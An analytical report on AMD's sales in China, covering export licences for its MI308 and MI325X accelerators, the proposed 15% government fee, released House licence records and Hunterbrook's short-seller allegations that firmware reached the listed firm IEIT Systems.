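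AMD's annual filings allow a comparison with earlier years:

| Year | Billed to China and Hong Kong | Share of AMD's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.7 billion | 26% |
| 2022 | $5.2 billion | 22% |
| 2023 | $3.4 billion | 15% |
| 2024 | $6.2 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $7.75 billion | 22.4% |

China's share of AMD's sales was higher in 2019, before the US limited any AI chips, than in 2025, although the dollar amount more than quadrupled over that period. Export controls explain little of the fall in 2023, because demand for personal computers was weak that year and AMD still sold too few accelerators for limits on them to have much effect.

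These figures are based on where AMD sends the bill. A Chinese manufacturer may put an AMD processor into a laptop that it sells in Germany, so the 22.4% probably overstates how much AMD technology stays in China. The figure can also leave out sales to Chinese companies that buy through a subsidiary abroad.

Most of AMD's China revenue comes from products other than AI accelerators, chiefly processors for PCs and servers. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, about 1.1% of the company's $34.6 billion revenue for the year and 5% of its China billings. It had also sold some MI308s early in the year, before they needed a licence, but gave no separate figure for those sales. If they came to $700 million, the amount of revenue AMD expected to lose in the following quarter, the chip would have made up about 14% of the year's China billings.

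### The calls from 2023 to August 2025

Su told analysts on 1 August 2023 that AMD would comply fully with US export controls but saw "an opportunity to develop product for our customer set in China", meaning customers looking for AI chips. BIS tightened its limits less than three months later, and AMD then developed the weaker accelerators that Lee and Hawkins reported on in 2024.

Su's statement to investors about AMD's plan for AI chips in China seems slightly at odds with what she told podcast listeners in her Code Conference interview that September, when she described the company's business there as mostly consumer goods. Both were accurate, because AMD had a plan to sell AI chips in China but had not yet sold many.

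In April 2025, the US began requiring a licence to export AMD's MI308 chip to China. AMD told the US securities regulator that it might have to take charges of up to $800 million for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, according to Evertiq's *AMD braces for potential $800 million hit from US export controls* (2025). The company said it would apply for licences but might not get them.

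On the 6 May earnings call, AMD also forecast that the requirement would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025, including $700 million in the second quarter. Su said most of the loss would fall in the second and third quarters. She still expected AMD's revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a strong double-digit percentage that year.

The $800 million and $1.5 billion figures measure different things, so adding them would be a mistake. The first is the cost of chips and parts that AMD had made or committed to buy and might never sell. The second is the sales it expected to miss, before subtracting what those chips would have cost to make.

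Two days after that call, Su gave the Senate a written statement that did not mention China. It also left out AMD's new forecast that a single licensing decision would cause a loss equal to about 4% of its annual revenue.

AMD took the charge, about $800 million, in the second quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 43% by the company's preferred measure and would have been 54% without the charge. On the August call, Su said the restrictions had effectively eliminated MI308 sales to China. She said AMD's AI revenue had fallen from a year earlier because of this and the switch to a new generation of chips. By then the administration had said it would consider licences, but AMD left the MI308 out of its next forecast.

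### "A pretty dynamic situation"

AMD had some of those licences by the call of 4 November 2025. The transcript (AMD, 2025) shows that China was a small part of the conversation. Su did not bring up the MI308 in her opening remarks, and only one of the ten analysts who spoke asked about it. She mentioned it once unprompted, to point out that AMD's data-centre business had done well "without any MI308 sales".

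The analyst, Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley, asked how much the chip could add if AMD were able to ship it. Su said the situation was "pretty dynamic", so AMD had included no MI308 revenue in its fourth-quarter forecast. She thanked the administration for supporting some licences. She said AMD was still working out with customers how much they wanted and would know more in a couple of months. Moore then asked whether AMD had chips ready to sell. Su said it had "some work in process", meaning partly finished stock.

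A licence had therefore removed only one obstacle. Su was now uncertain about what Chinese customers would order, rather than what Washington would allow.

The caution also made AMD's next results look better. The company had forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $9.6 billion, give or take $300 million, and reported about $10.3 billion. MI308 sales of $390 million made up more than half of the gap between the forecast's midpoint and the result. Without them, revenue would have been near the top of the forecast range. It was not improper to leave out sales that depended on two governments, and AMD had said clearly that it was doing so. But investors had been warned in advance that the controls would cost $1.5 billion, and they learned of the partial recovery only afterwards.

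AMD also reversed about $360 million of the earlier $800 million charge because it could now use inventory it had written down.

In February 2026 Su said that the fourth-quarter sales had filled orders from very early in 2025. Customers had placed those orders before the licence requirement existed, so the $390 million in sales does not necessarily show that demand was returning. She expected about $100 million more in the first quarter but declined to forecast further ahead, again calling the situation dynamic. She also said that AMD had applied for licences to sell the MI325, a stronger accelerator.

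AMD has since grown so much that the MI308 would add little to its revenue. AMD forecasts revenue of about $17 billion for the last quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching* (Faisal, 2026). Another $390 million of MI308 sales would be about 2% of that.

### The 15% fee

Su said at a WIRED event in San Francisco on 4 December 2025 that AMD had licences to ship some MI308 chips to China and was ready to pay the US government 15% on those shipments, Reuters reported. A 15% fee on the fourth quarter's $390 million in MI308 sales to China would be about $58.5 million, less than 0.2% of AMD's revenue for the year.

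Because the 15% fee applies to revenue, it would take more than 15% of AMD's profit on a chip sold at a normal margin. If a chip costs half its price to make, the fee would take 30% of the remaining half. The MI308s that AMD sold in late 2025 were different because AMD had already written down much of that stock, so selling it and keeping 85% of the price was far better than not selling it.

The legal objection to the fee comes from the US Constitution, which says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports that the government had called a fee for services, because exporters paid a percentage of their cargo's value, which did not match the services they used. A 15% share of chip revenue has the same weakness. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law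 behind most of BIS's powers, also forbids fees for processing licence applications.

The government's best defence is that AMD and Nvidia agreed to pay, which makes the money part of a bargain rather than a tax. That is hard to reconcile with the licence requirement, since neither company could ship without the government's permission. But the agreement makes a court case less likely, because the companies best placed to sue want the licences, and $58.5 million is a small sum to risk them over.

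It was also unclear how the government would collect the money. Nvidia told its investors in August 2025 that officials expected the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. *AMD · CIK 2488*, a digest of AMD's filings, lists the 15% claim among the company's uncertainties. In January 2026 the administration chose a different method for some advanced AI chips, a 25% tariff charged when they enter the United States on their way to foreign buyers. This looks like an attempt to avoid the constitutional ban, which covers duties on exports but not imports.

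Su's willingness to pay made commercial sense, but it fits poorly with the "clear, consistent" rules she had asked the Senate for in May. A fee that officials negotiate with two companies and do not write down is neither clear nor consistent. It also does nothing for security, because if an MI308 would help the Chinese military, it would help just as much after AMD had paid.

### Chips that Washington approved and AMD had not shipped

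The applications that Su mentioned in February became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of confidential records on AMD's and Nvidia's requests to sell AI chips to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). BIS had approved more than 879,000 of 3.4 million chips. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some of the approved buyers are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military.

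The fullest account of AMD's part is Hunterbrook Media's *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (2026). A fund affiliated with Hunterbrook was betting against AMD's shares, so Hunterbrook had a reason to choose the least flattering details, but its numbers come from a Commerce Department table. AMD filed eight applications for its MI325X, each for 75,000 chips. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved four of them, covering 300,000 chips, about a third of all the chips approved. The buyers were subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, the video company Kuaishou, and the ride-hailing company DiDi. In every application, AMD rated the risk of the chips being diverted to someone else as "low".

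None of the approved chips, AMD's or Nvidia's, had shipped by that date.

The committee blacked out the prices in these applications, but at an assumed $10,000 a chip, 300,000 chips would bring in $3 billion, nearly eight times AMD's MI308 sales in late 2025. At that price, accelerators would no longer be a small part of AMD's sales in China. Su's refusal in February to forecast such sales looks sensible, since three months later AMD still had none, even though it held licences.

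That same month, Su met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads trade talks with the United States. AMD had good reason to want to talk to Beijing, because Washington had allowed it to sell the chips but China's import rules and its pressure on companies to buy from Huawei could still stop the sale.

Beijing also has influence over AMD's much larger business in ordinary processors. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that Chinese procurement guidelines were steering government offices away from computers with Intel and AMD processors. When China's competition regulator approved AMD's purchase of the chipmaker Xilinx in January 2022, it required AMD to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which US export rules can make difficult.

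### The Hunterbrook allegations

Hours before the committee released its files, Hunterbrook published "AMD Has Its Own China Problem", a report on the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems. The US had put IEIT on the Entity List in March 2025 over its role in China's supercomputer programme. IEIT therefore needs a licence even for ordinary server processors that AMD can sell freely to other Chinese buyers.

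Hunterbrook had examined IEIT's software updates for servers with AMD processors and found at least six versions of AMD's startup firmware that were newer than the listing. This firmware gets a processor running when a server is switched on. Faisal writes that the latest update dated from 19 October 2026 and contained firmware AMD had released in July.

Server makers build this firmware into their own systems, and need a business relationship with AMD to do so, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Stock Dives 15% Over Shortseller Report Alleging Export Control Violations*. AMD does not offer it for public download, so IEIT must have got it from AMD or from somebody who had it from AMD.

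Hunterbrook pointed to three possible intermediaries that are not on the Entity List: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. China Money Network reports that their firmware files were 99.94% identical to IEIT's. Kaytus's audited accounts list IEIT as its ultimate holding company. Aivres was an IEIT subsidiary under another name in 2022. A later dispute over who owned it ended in a settlement without a court ruling.

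Hunterbrook acknowledged that its report did not show how the firmware reached IEIT, whether anyone had a licence to supply it, or whether AMD knew, and that it had not established any breach of export law. It argued that a software update can count as an export, citing a settlement in which each update sent to a listed company was a separate violation. No regulator has applied that reasoning to AMD.

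The committee's files add a possible but loose connection. They list eight companies, including Maginfra and Aivres, as possible installers in Nvidia's applications. According to the files, "some" of the eight also appeared as final recipients in AMD's applications, but the files don't specify which. The committee did not accuse either chipmaker of specific wrongdoing.

Even so, the firmware findings raise a problem for the compliance programme that AMD described to the Senate in 2025. Reviewing orders and tracing sales records can show where a processor went, but would reveal little about a file that one server maker passes to its parent company.

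Hunterbrook also pointed to $67 million in licensing income that AMD earned in 2025, which it traced to two Chinese ventures that have been on the Entity List since 2019. AMD's stake in those ventures was already public, and the income is about 0.2% of its revenue. The restriction on companies at least half owned by listed firms could matter more. It may return when its suspension ends on 10 January 2027, according to Faisal. It would probably cover Kaytus, based on the information about its owner in that company's accounts.

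AMD's shares fell as much as 11% on 19 November and closed 7.7% lower, at $489.19. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Plunges Nearly 10% as Hunterbrook Short Report on China Ties* (2026) reported that they were down nearly 10% more during trading the next day. Besides making the firmware allegation, Hunterbrook had attacked AMD's financing of its own customers, which it put at more than $33 billion in guarantees and other commitments. The House files also came out on the first afternoon, and Nvidia was facing investigations of its own. The fall in the share price is therefore a poor measure of how seriously investors took the export allegation. Hunterbrook's fund, which had disclosed its short position, benefited from the fall.

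An AMD spokesperson said the report "misrepresents AMD's business practices and relationships" and that the company complies with US export laws. AMD did not explain publicly how IEIT might have obtained the firmware. Neither Hunterbrook's follow-up nor Faisal's account quotes Su.
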